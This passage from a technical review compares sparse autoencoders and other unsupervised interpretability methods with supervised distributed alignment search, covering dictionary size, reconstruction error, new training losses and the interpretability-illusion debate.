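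The larger dictionary has a lower loss, but it has a gap on interchange interventions that the smaller one didn't have. Suppose the base input is a blue square, the counterfactual is a red circle, and we want to change only the colour. With six latents, swapping the three colour latents gives a red square. With nine, the "red square" latent is inactive on both inputs, so no swap of latent activities can turn it on. This failure affects every pair that differs in both colour and shape, which is 44% of random pairs if all combinations are equally common.

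To look for combined latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents, treating each atom as an activation. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four per atom. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. But it explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and a model may well use "Einstein" as a variable in its own right.

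Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They didn't test SAEs as large as Anthropic's. Even if their conclusion is right, an SAE could still match DAS, since the right latents need to exist at only one of the sizes tried.

### The error that remains

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error vector, which is the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. They called the error the map couldn't predict the nonlinear error. In middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the part the map could predict shrank as SAEs grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was held fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

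The two parts of the error seem to contain different things. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE trained on the nonlinear error had a higher loss and less interpretable latents. This suggests that most features SAEs have yet to learn are in the linear part, where a wider SAE could still recover them. The nonlinear error still damaged the model's predictions, about as much as its size would suggest. A slower method of choosing latents reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause.

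If part of a target lies in the nonlinear error, a larger dictionary may still not let MIB's swaps change that part. Engels and colleagues didn't measure how much of any DAS subspace lies in that error.

Curvature may be one source of the persistent error. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the same two models, and found that extra width helped much less in some layers than in others. Near five-sixths of the way through the network, the exponent on dictionary size was within about 0.03 of the one Gao and colleagues measured at that depth in GPT-4. It was lower in the middle layers, where DAS could isolate the answer position in Gemma.

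Zaher and colleagues related these differences to the shape of the cloud of activations. They measured its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions of movement within the cloud from a typical point, and its curvature, which is how quickly it bends away from a flat surface. A few active latents span a flat subspace, so they reconstruct a curved cloud with some error. When the researchers held out blocks of neighbouring layers, these two measurements predicted the benefit of a wider dictionary better than layer depth did, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other.

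Intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial clouds in which they varied the two separately. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, at least for clouds of seven or more dimensions. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained in the largest SAE, and the SAEs reconstructed flat clouds almost perfectly. But the largest SAE had only 4,096 latents, and only six Gemma layers had enough SAE sizes to estimate a lasting error. It is unknown whether that error would persist at much larger widths.

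### Features that take up many latents

Larger dictionaries may also use their extra latents on features they have already found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and gets nᵢ latents, the total loss is

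p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where Lᵢ is the loss on feature i. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and further latents don't help. If all features are like this, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the N most common features, and growing it adds rarer ones.

A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as the circle that seems to represent the days of the week. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly because each latent could cover a shorter arc, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. In a large dictionary, training might add another latent to a common feature's circle instead of a first latent for a rare feature.

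To work out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find about six times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

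Real SAEs may avoid this problem. The value β = 0.05 comes from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, on which every point is the same distance from the centre. When that distance varied, as it probably does in language models, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. If many latents shared a small manifold, their atoms should be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few nearly parallel atoms in Gemma Scope SAEs, although the atoms were closer together than random ones would be. They leave open which case applies, and the value of α is also uncertain.

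A dictionary that covers a circle with many latents can still match DAS on that circle. Any two non-parallel atoms in the circle's plane span it, so a researcher can reproduce a two-dimensional DAS swap by swapping the activation's whole component in that plane. But using so many latents on the circle may leave none for some rarer variables.

### Dictionary size in probing and intervention tests

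In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Reconstruction generally improved with size, as did a language model's ability to describe the latents. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues also adapted SHIFT, the test that removes gender-related latents from a classifier of professions. Larger SAEs of most designs did worse on it, even when the researchers varied how many latents they removed, but larger Matryoshka SAEs generally did better.

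Short training may account for part of the decline. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every size on 500 million tokens, but Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-2 Small grows as about n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. By that rule, the largest SAEs needed roughly five times as many tokens as the smallest. However, SAEs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final scores on many measures within 50 million tokens.

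SAEBench also includes interchange interventions on RAVEL, scored by how well a swap changes one attribute while preserving the others. A supervised method that combines DAS with a learned mask scored 0.87, which is a common target for SAEs of any size. Karvonen and colleagues left the reconstruction error out of these swaps because including it often lowered scores by about 0.02. MIB includes the error, so MIB's method may slightly understate what SAEs can do on RAVEL.

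For probing, a dictionary's width (its total number of latents) seems to matter less than the number of active latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found width "relatively unimportant" in SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) repeats its probing tests with 32,000 latents instead of 16,000. Its design again did best on one set of tasks with 320 active latents, far more than most SAEs use. These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' improvement on 61 tasks, but that test used only the best latent and a much smaller language model.

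Better reconstruction doesn't ensure better latents, even on artificial data whose true features are known. In the benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the SAEs that reconstructed best were poor at probing and at recovering the true features. Matryoshka SAEs were best at both despite poor reconstruction. All of these SAEs had fewer latents than there were features, to imitate the shortage that *SynthSAEBench* assumes exists in language models.

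### What a curve of the gap would show

MIB reports only one set of SAE scores per language model, so it doesn't show how the gap changes with dictionary size. To test whether larger dictionaries close the gap, we could measure it on variables the model is known to use and plot it against the number of latents, keeping k at the dimension DAS needs. Training every dictionary to convergence with several seeds and adding a control with untrained atoms would avoid some of the problems with existing comparisons.

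The case for scale would be stronger if the gap shrank steadily towards zero, and faster than in the control. It would be weaker if the gap widened, or if it levelled off well above zero while reconstruction kept improving. The cosine between the chosen atoms and the DAS subspace predicted recovery in causal sparse distillation, so plotting it against dictionary size would give a version of the same curve with less compute.

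For a single variable, the gap might not shrink smoothly as the dictionary grows. If SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, the gap for a rare variable could stay flat until the dictionary was large enough to include it, then drop sharply. It could widen again if the latent later split or merged with others. A flat gap up to a million latents would therefore be weak evidence that larger dictionaries don't close it when the variable is very rare, and stronger evidence when the variable is common, such as the country a city is in. Rarity probably doesn't explain MIB's results on the country variable, where SAE latents scored about the same on average as a swap that does nothing.

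## Unsupervised objectives that use more than reconstruction

Extra latents help with a target variable only if the training loss rewards a latent for it. Researchers have therefore also tried to improve the loss without naming a target. Some new losses contain assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space, or about how they change from one token to the next. Others use the language model's later layers or its outputs. (A loss that includes concept labels, or interchange interventions on a chosen variable, is supervised.)

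Better assumptions about activations can distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct the same data equally well. The two models described earlier have identical activations (u, v), but one uses u and v separately while the other uses u + v and u − v. Telling them apart requires information about the later layers. Whether a loss relies on assumptions about activations or on information about later layers, someone still has to find the target among the results.

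### The geometry that each sparsifier assumes

Hindupur and colleagues derive each sparsifier's assumptions by working out where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when e·x + b exceeds a threshold, where e is its row of the encoder matrix, so it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a concept is present only when the activation's length along some direction is between 1 and 2. A latent that is active at 1.5 but not at 0.5 must also be active at 3, so no single latent can represent this concept.

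A TopK latent is active only when it is among the k largest, so the region where it is active depends on the other latents and can have a more complicated shape. But k is the same for every input, so if truth takes up one dimension and the day of the week takes up two, k suits at most one of them. BatchTopK instead keeps the kB largest values in a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that BatchTopK applies one fixed threshold to all latents after training. This brings back the flat boundaries.

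Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE, SpaDE, for concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions. It found concepts that the other SAE designs missed, so a low score for one design is weak evidence about the others.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address feature absorption, in which sparsity rewards a dictionary for merging a general feature with a specific one. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation without help from the rest, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

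L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the five sizes.

The earlier "lion" example shows why this helps. Words starting with L have the direction p, and "lion" adds a direction c at right angles to it, both of length one. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for p. If that latent stays active on "lion", the small dictionary misses only c, and its squared error is 1. If a merged latent for p + c replaces it, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing on "lion", and its squared error is 2. If "lion" appears in 5% of inputs, merging now adds 0.05 to the average error and saves an average of 0.05 active latents. Merging therefore lowers the total loss only if the penalty for each active latent is greater than 1.

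The small dictionary may still distort the general feature a little. If words starting with L make up 25% of inputs, and we ignore the sparsity penalty, tilting the atom for p about 7 degrees towards c minimizes the total error. This tilt is a mild form of the hedging that occurs in narrow dictionaries, and it would barely affect a swap along p.

On Gemma, with an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent on average to represent a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three, which matters for matching DAS when k is small. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. With more active latents, its reconstructions were less accurate than those of other designs but preserved the model's ability to predict text about as well.

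Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large dictionaries come from short-sighted objectives and are not fundamental. Their results support this for absorption and splitting, but don't show that training finds the same general latents each time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee this across runs or sparsity levels.

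### Latents that persist from token to token

A standard SAE treats each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies if we read the sparsity penalty as a prior, a statement of which latent values are likely before we see the data. Adding up penalties over T tokens corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λS(z₁)) × … × exp(−λS(z_T))

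Under this prior, the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token, and the expected number of active latents is the same at every position. In language-model activations, however, Lubana and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises with position in the text, and that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of an activation's variance.

A wrong prior has a limited effect when the data clearly favor one sparse code, and ordinary SAEs do have latents that stay active through a passage. The prior matters more when several codes fit almost equally well. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if an SAE can use no more latents than the local dimension of the activations, nearby activations will sometimes have different sets of active latents. Swapping a fixed set of latents would then work for one activation and fail for another close to it.

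Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that an attention mechanism predicts from earlier tokens and a sparse part, at right angles to the first, that carries the new information. They call this method a Temporal SAE in the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It correctly parsed garden path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammar, and found event boundaries in stories. Existing SAEs did poorly on both tasks.

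The name also belongs to a different method, by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that meaning changes slowly through a text while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the latents for slowly changing features and use a nested loss, so that these latents must reconstruct the activation alone as well as together with the rest. They then add a contrastive term. Let zᵢ be the reserved latents at a token in text i, zᵢ′ the same latents at the token before it, and s the cosine similarity. In a batch of N texts, the term is

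−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)]

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles reversed. It is low when neighbouring tokens have similar latents and tokens from different texts don't. Simply penalising the difference between neighbours would be cheaper, but the latents could satisfy that by hardly varying at all. When Bhalla and colleagues tried it on Pythia 160M, probes on five latents lost 0.07 in accuracy on the topic of exam questions and 0.10 on which question a token came from.

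On Gemma 2 2B, the contrastive SAE and a Matryoshka SAE each explained 75% of the variance, and a BatchTopK SAE explained 76%. The contrastive SAE's latents supported much better probes for topic and context than the other SAEs' latents did, with little or no loss on parts of speech. Steering with them also gave a better balance between changing the text and keeping it coherent. In a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, the latents revealed that rejected replies tended to be longer, without anyone specifying length in advance. Bhalla and colleagues accept that unsupervised methods may have no advantage over supervised ones when a harm is already known and easy to measure.

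Unlike the standard loss, the contrastive loss changes if we shuffle the tokens, so it uses some of the extra structure over time that makes hidden variables recoverable under the conditions Hyvärinen and colleagues give. It would favour u + v over u and v if the sum stayed constant through a passage while u and v fluctuated. But it would give two models the same dictionary if they produced the same sequences of activations.

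The assumption also suits some targets better than others. The topic or language of a text persists for many tokens. But in MIB, DAS found the position of the right answer at only a few tokens, so the contrastive term does not reward representing it. Pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one raised probe accuracy on context by 0.11 and lowered it on grammar by 0.10. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens and uses Bhalla and colleagues' loss as a baseline.

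### Subspaces that vary independently

DAS looks for a subspace, so an unsupervised method could look for subspaces directly. Huang and Hahn (2025) do this in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They start from the fact that a variable takes one value at a time; the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". Features that exclude each other can share a small subspace without much interference, while features that occur together need separate directions. They therefore expect each variable to have its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

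Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), looks for a rotation that reveals such subspaces. Suppose one variable has three possible directions in a horizontal plane, another points up or down, and every activation is the sum of one direction from each. Seen from above, the activations fall on three lines, so each is close to another. Seen from the side, the two variables mix and fill a plane, and neighbours are farther apart. NDM multiplies N activations by an orthogonal matrix R, divides the coordinates into S blocks, and adjusts R to minimise

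L(R) = (1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the n-th rotated activation and ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾ is its nearest neighbour within that block.

The loss also has a looser justification that doesn't need exclusive features. Distances to nearest neighbours give an estimate of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The total correlation between blocks is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

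Rotation doesn't change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the separate blocks makes them less dependent on one another. The match is approximate because entropy depends on the logarithm of the distance. Huang and Hahn found that including the logarithm didn't help.

The method also has to learn the number and size of the subspaces from the data. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, training starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each. At regular intervals, the program estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks, or how much information one block provides about the other. It divides this estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions, merges pairs whose result exceeds a threshold, up to S/8 pairs at a time, and continues training. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. The best configuration produced 11 to 13 subspaces in each of four layers.

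Huang and Hahn tested these subspaces on GPT-2 Small, using five places where earlier research had established what information the model carries. Four tests use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". The fifth uses "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Each test swaps one subspace at a time between two inputs and records the effect Δₛ on the output. A Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, then shows how concentrated the effects are:

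Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

It is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has all of the effect. A very large subspace could produce a high score just by containing everything, so Huang and Hahn also divide the effects by each subspace's dimension and by its variance. The table gives the average of the three versions. The SAE baseline groups latents with similar atoms into clusters and extracts a subspace from each. Layers are numbered from 0.

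| Information swapped | NDM | Clustered SAE latents | Principal components | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| The repeated name, layer 8 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Last two digits of the first year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
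| Average | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The clearest case was the previous token, where swapping the best subspace changed the output by 3.60 in log odds and swapping the next best changed it by 0.03. For the year, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for the runner-up. NDM's lead is less clear in layer 8. Without the adjustments for dimension and variance, the clustered SAE latents scored higher on both tests there, for example 0.74 against 0.50 for the name.

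Huang and Hahn tried 24 NDM configurations and picked the one that scored best on these same five tests. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so the reported 0.71 is somewhat too high. This selection doesn't explain NDM's lead over SAEs, because the SAE baseline was also the best of several configurations, and 22 of the 24 NDM configurations beat it. Huang and Hahn trained NDM on general text. With a different collection of text, the best configuration's average fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

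None of the baselines was supervised, so the tests don't show how close NDM comes to DAS. A high Gini coefficient also doesn't show that a subspace carries only the target. The tests don't check whether interchange interventions leave other variables unchanged, as they must. The smallest possible subspace has 32 dimensions, twice as many as Mueller and colleagues gave DAS for the answer position. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that this may be too coarse for variables with few values, such as sentiment.

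NDM was also applied to two larger models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. The prompts made a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for his field. The model could repeat the statement or rely on what it had learned in training. In Qwen, replacing the contents of one subspace with those from a run with an invented name made the model repeat the statement every time, which suggests that the subspace helps retrieve stored knowledge. A swap meant to disrupt only the copying of the statement had no such effect in that subspace, but it did have an effect in another.

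These prompts use names from RAVEL, but Huang and Hahn avoided its usual task of separating attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so the two have high mutual information, and NDM might merge them. DAS can separate the two because its training pairs specify which attribute should change. NDM is therefore likely to fail on some of the variables that MIB tests, even if the model represents them separately.

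NDM avoids the problem of interchangeable rotations when the model's variables are nearly independent and have mutually exclusive values. It does not take the later layers into account. In the example with two models, u and v are independent, but u + v and u − v are not, since both are zero whenever u and v are, so NDM would choose u and v for both models.

### Losses that include the model's output

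The direct way to include later layers is to run them during training. Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Let p be the language model's output distribution and p̂ its output distribution when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x. The loss is

L = KL(p ‖ p̂) + λS(z)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. These SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than standard ones while using fewer active latents.

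The end-to-end loss can distinguish some models that have identical activations. Suppose the output depends only on u + v in one model and only on u in another, and the dictionary has a single latent. An activation-only objective gives the same result for both. End-to-end training can reach zero divergence in the first model if the latent equals u + v, but not if it equals u, because v would be lost. In the second model, a latent equal to u is enough, and it is active less often than one equal to u + v.

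It doesn't separate the original pair of models. In both, the output depends on u + v and u − v, which together determine the whole activation. A dictionary with latents for u and v reconstructs every activation perfectly, so the divergence is zero in both models, and the sparsity term still favours u and v. The loss depends on whether the reconstruction preserves the output, and many dictionaries can do this without matching how later layers compute it.

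The atoms can also be underdetermined. If the output depends only on u + v and the latent equals u + v, any atom whose coordinates sum to 1 gives the right output. Both (½, ½) and (3, −2) work, but (3, −2) would produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Braun and colleagues also trained a version that penalises errors in the activations of later layers, which discourages reconstructions that produce the right output through unusual activations in those layers.

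Gradients provide similar information with less computation. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo et al., 2024) changed TopK so that the choice of active latents also depends on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation. In the pair of models above, the gradient points along (1, 1) when the output depends on u + v and along (1, 0) when it depends on u. At the same sparsity, the modified SAEs preserved the model's performance better than ordinary TopK SAEs.

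A dictionary that better preserves the model's output doesn't always have better latents. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Karvonen showed that training end-to-end for only the last 25 million tokens gives most of the benefit of full end-to-end training, reducing the damage to the model's predictions by 20% to 50%. But SAEBench scores rose on some tests and fell on others.

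A loss can also encourage sparse connections between latents in different parts of the model. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik and colleagues train one SAE on the input of a layer's feedforward block and another on its output. They penalise the derivatives of the output latents with respect to the input latents, so that each output latent depends on few input latents.

To apply the same idea to the original pair of models, suppose one model's next layer has one latent that depends only on u + v and another that depends only on u − v. If the input latents are u and v, an average of 0.2 are active per input and each affects both output latents, giving 0.40 connections. If they are u + v and u − v, an average of 0.38 are active and each affects one output latent, giving 0.38 connections. The second dictionary is the right one for this model, and it has 0.02 fewer connections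 but 0.18 more active latents. Its loss is therefore lower only if the penalty for a connection is more than nine times the penalty for an active latent. In the model that uses u and v separately, the dictionary of u and v has both fewer active latents and fewer connections. A loss of this kind can therefore distinguish the two models, but sparse activations may provide little evidence for doing so.

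### Behaviour classes in place of concept labels

Goyal and colleagues apply the sparsity assumption to behaviour instead of activations. In their main example, a language model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, and its answer for accountants depends on the person's gender. Its probability of answering yes therefore falls into four ranges, or behaviour classes. Researchers can define the classes by hand or find them by clustering the probabilities. Training uses the class of each input but no labels for gender or occupation.

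Their central assumption is that, for each concept, there is some pair of classes that this concept alone separates. Moving between the classes always requires changing that concept, and for some inputs changing it is enough. For example, gender alone separates men and women with medium-income occupations. Training adjusts an encoder τ, which compresses the model's final-layer activation to a few numbers. One part of the loss makes these numbers predict the behaviour class. The other looks for at least one pair of inputs, i from class k and j from class l, that makes

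‖τ(xⱼ) − τ(xᵢ) − δ_kl‖²

small, where δ_kl is a learned vector with only one nonzero entry. If the assumption holds and behaviour depends on the concepts through a linear map and a softmax, the method recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

This kind of assumption could solve the problem with u + v and u − v. If two behaviour classes differ only in u + v, moving between them changes one number in the right representation, which uses u + v and u − v, and two numbers in a representation that uses u and v, regardless of how sparse the activations are.

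To test their method on known concepts, Goyal and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on real biographies. They measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each learned number represents at most one concept. Their method scored 0.86, and the same encoder without the sparse-change term scored 0.05. They also tested public SAEs, using a classifier to pick the two latents that best predicted the behaviour class. The best layer scored 0.49. Using labels to pick the best latent for each concept raised the SAEs' top score to 0.76. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which trains on the behaviour classes, while the SAEs don't.

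Goyal and colleagues also simulated the behaviour in this test, assigning each biography a probability of "yes" based on the person's gender and occupation rather than using Llama's own answers. The test shows that the method can extract two concepts from Llama's activations, but not that Llama uses them. The classes also contain a lot of information about the concepts, since a medium-income person's class reveals their gender.

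Goyal and colleagues used Llama's own behaviour in a study of refusals, grouping prompts by how likely the model was to refuse them and training a two-dimensional representation. Harmful, harmless and merely harmful-looking prompts separated along its two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They didn't test whether moving along either axis changes whether the model refuses.

The method needs a behaviour to explain and the number of concepts to look for, so it can't produce a general dictionary. It suits a researcher who knows which behaviour matters but doesn't yet have the causal model that DAS requires.

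### Learning the causal model as well

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the whole causal model from a network's neurons. They assume that a few hidden factors summarise how neurons affect one another. Some neurons determine a factor's value, and the factor in turn affects other neurons. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever one neuron affects another. If there are m factors, A is the Boolean product of a table Q, which records the neurons that feed each factor, and a table R, which records the neurons that each factor affects:

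Aᵢⱼ = 1 if Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for some factor k

This is the low-rank assumption, because m is smaller than the number of neurons. It doesn't make the factors unique, since one could often split a factor in two without changing A. Saulus and colleagues therefore also assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one affected only by that factor.

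In a small example, neuron a feeds factor 1, neuron b feeds factor 2, and neuron c feeds both. Factor 1 affects neurons d and f, and factor 2 affects e and f. The table A therefore lists d and f for a, e and f for b, and d, e and f for c. The list for c contains the other two lists, but neither of those contains another. These two shortest lists belong to the anchors, a and b, and each gives exactly the neurons that one factor affects.

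Saulus and colleagues prove that Q and R are then unique up to the order of the factors. Each factor's values are determined only up to a reversible relabelling, or up to scale and shift if each factor is a weighted sum of neurons. They also prove that the model over the factors is a valid causal abstraction, so interventions on neurons correspond to interventions on factors.

Training fits a model that predicts each neuron from earlier ones through the factors, with constraints that enforce anchors and sparsity and rule out loops. It uses activations from several layers together, so the training data would differ between two networks that have the same activations at one layer but different later computations.

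On artificial data, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones across 13 experiments. Saulus and colleagues chose among training runs by how well each predicted validation data, which needs no labels. When all the relationships were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63, as expected from the theory. However, a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

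They then trained five small networks, each with 96 neurons in three hidden layers, to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person would check divisibility by 2 and by 3. With three factors, the nonlinear measure of agreement averaged 0.72 for concepts related to the task and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. Divisibility by 3 was much less clear, at 0.32 on the nonlinear measure. Divisibility by 6 scored 0.55, but some factor should track it because it is the networks' output.

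Saulus and colleagues point out that low agreement on divisibility by 3 might mean that the method failed or that the networks use another strategy. Changing a factor and checking whether the output changes accordingly could help decide between these explanations, but they leave that experiment for later. The method also needs the number of factors in advance, and choosing three here used some knowledge of the task.

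Anchors may be harder to find in a language model. In the small network that motivated DAS, a 20-degree rotation made both hidden neurons depend on both inputs, so neither could be an anchor. Superposition produces the same kind of mixing on a larger scale. One could apply the method to SAE latents instead of neurons, but it would then inherit the SAE's errors. Adjacent layers are also usually fully connected, so the method has to treat many weak connections as absent before any low-rank structure appears.

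### How far these methods have faced DAS

Matryoshka SAEs have come closest to a direct comparison with DAS, through SAEBench's RAVEL test, which has a DAS-based reference score. Bussmann and colleagues compared them only with other SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues compared their temporal SAEs with linear probes on the original activations, which tests prediction but not control. Goyal and colleagues discuss DAS but compare their method with SAEs and simpler encoders. Saulus and colleagues present their method as an alternative to testing models that experts propose, and their main experiments don't include DAS.

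NDM would be the easiest to test, because a researcher can swap one of its subspaces exactly as DAS does. Choosing one of 13 subspaces takes less than 4 bits of supervision. MIB's answer position would be a good first target, since it has no built-in dependence like the one between country and continent. For a fair test, the researcher would fix NDM's configuration in advance, give DAS the same number of dimensions and score both on new pairs.

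Of the unsupervised methods discussed so far, Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analyzers has been compared most directly with DAS on several variables, and its loss depends only on activations. In theory, losses that use later layers are more likely to find the variables a model computes with, but nobody has yet shown that they come closer to matching DAS.

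## Whether supervised search is a sound standard

A gap between DAS and a dictionary counts against the dictionary only if the model uses the subspace that DAS finds. DAS trains that subspace to control the output, so it might find one that the model doesn't use when it runs normally. A dictionary could then score far below DAS without having missed anything the model uses.

### The interpretability illusion

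Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen, and a two-dimensional example is enough to illustrate it. Suppose the activation we are studying has two coordinates, and the model passes a variable to its output by some other route. The first coordinate varies with the variable but has no effect on later layers. The second is zero on every input but would strongly affect later layers if it changed. The activation is (1, 0) on the base input and (−1, 0) on the counterfactual input.

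| Part of the activation replaced | Result | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | None |
| The part along (1, 1) | (0, −1) | Changes |

The two activations differ by (−2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding it to the base moves the second coordinate to −1, which it never normally reaches. Makelov and colleagues call the first axis causally disconnected and the second dormant. If the swapped direction is at angle α to the first axis, the second coordinate changes by 2 sin α cos α. This change is largest at 45 degrees, which can steer gradient descent toward the diagonal.

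All the activations lie on the first axis, so a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly with one atom along that axis and needs no other direction. Swapping its latents changes nothing, which is the right result because the model doesn't use this activation to pass on the variable. But DAS could score 100%, and the comparison would make the dictionary look like a complete failure.

Feedforward blocks make such pairs of directions likely. In GPT-2 Small, each block expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger vector have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues studied a task in which the model identifies who receives an object and has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information and heads in later layers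 read it, while the feedforward block in layer 8 contributes little.

They trained one DAS direction inside that block and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

| Part replaced | Inside the feedforward block | Residual stream |
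|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Inside the block, the effect mostly disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Neither problem arose in the residual stream. No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers instead removed the part ignored by three heads known to read the name's position. The test sentences used new templates, names, objects and places, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. DAS found a direction with a larger effect when the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the block is in the network rather than on what it has learned.

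### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion can also flag a direction that is plainly right, and they demonstrate this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. The network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal. Replacing it in a run on x = 1 with its value from a run on x = 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of this direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and calculate that a swap along the remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

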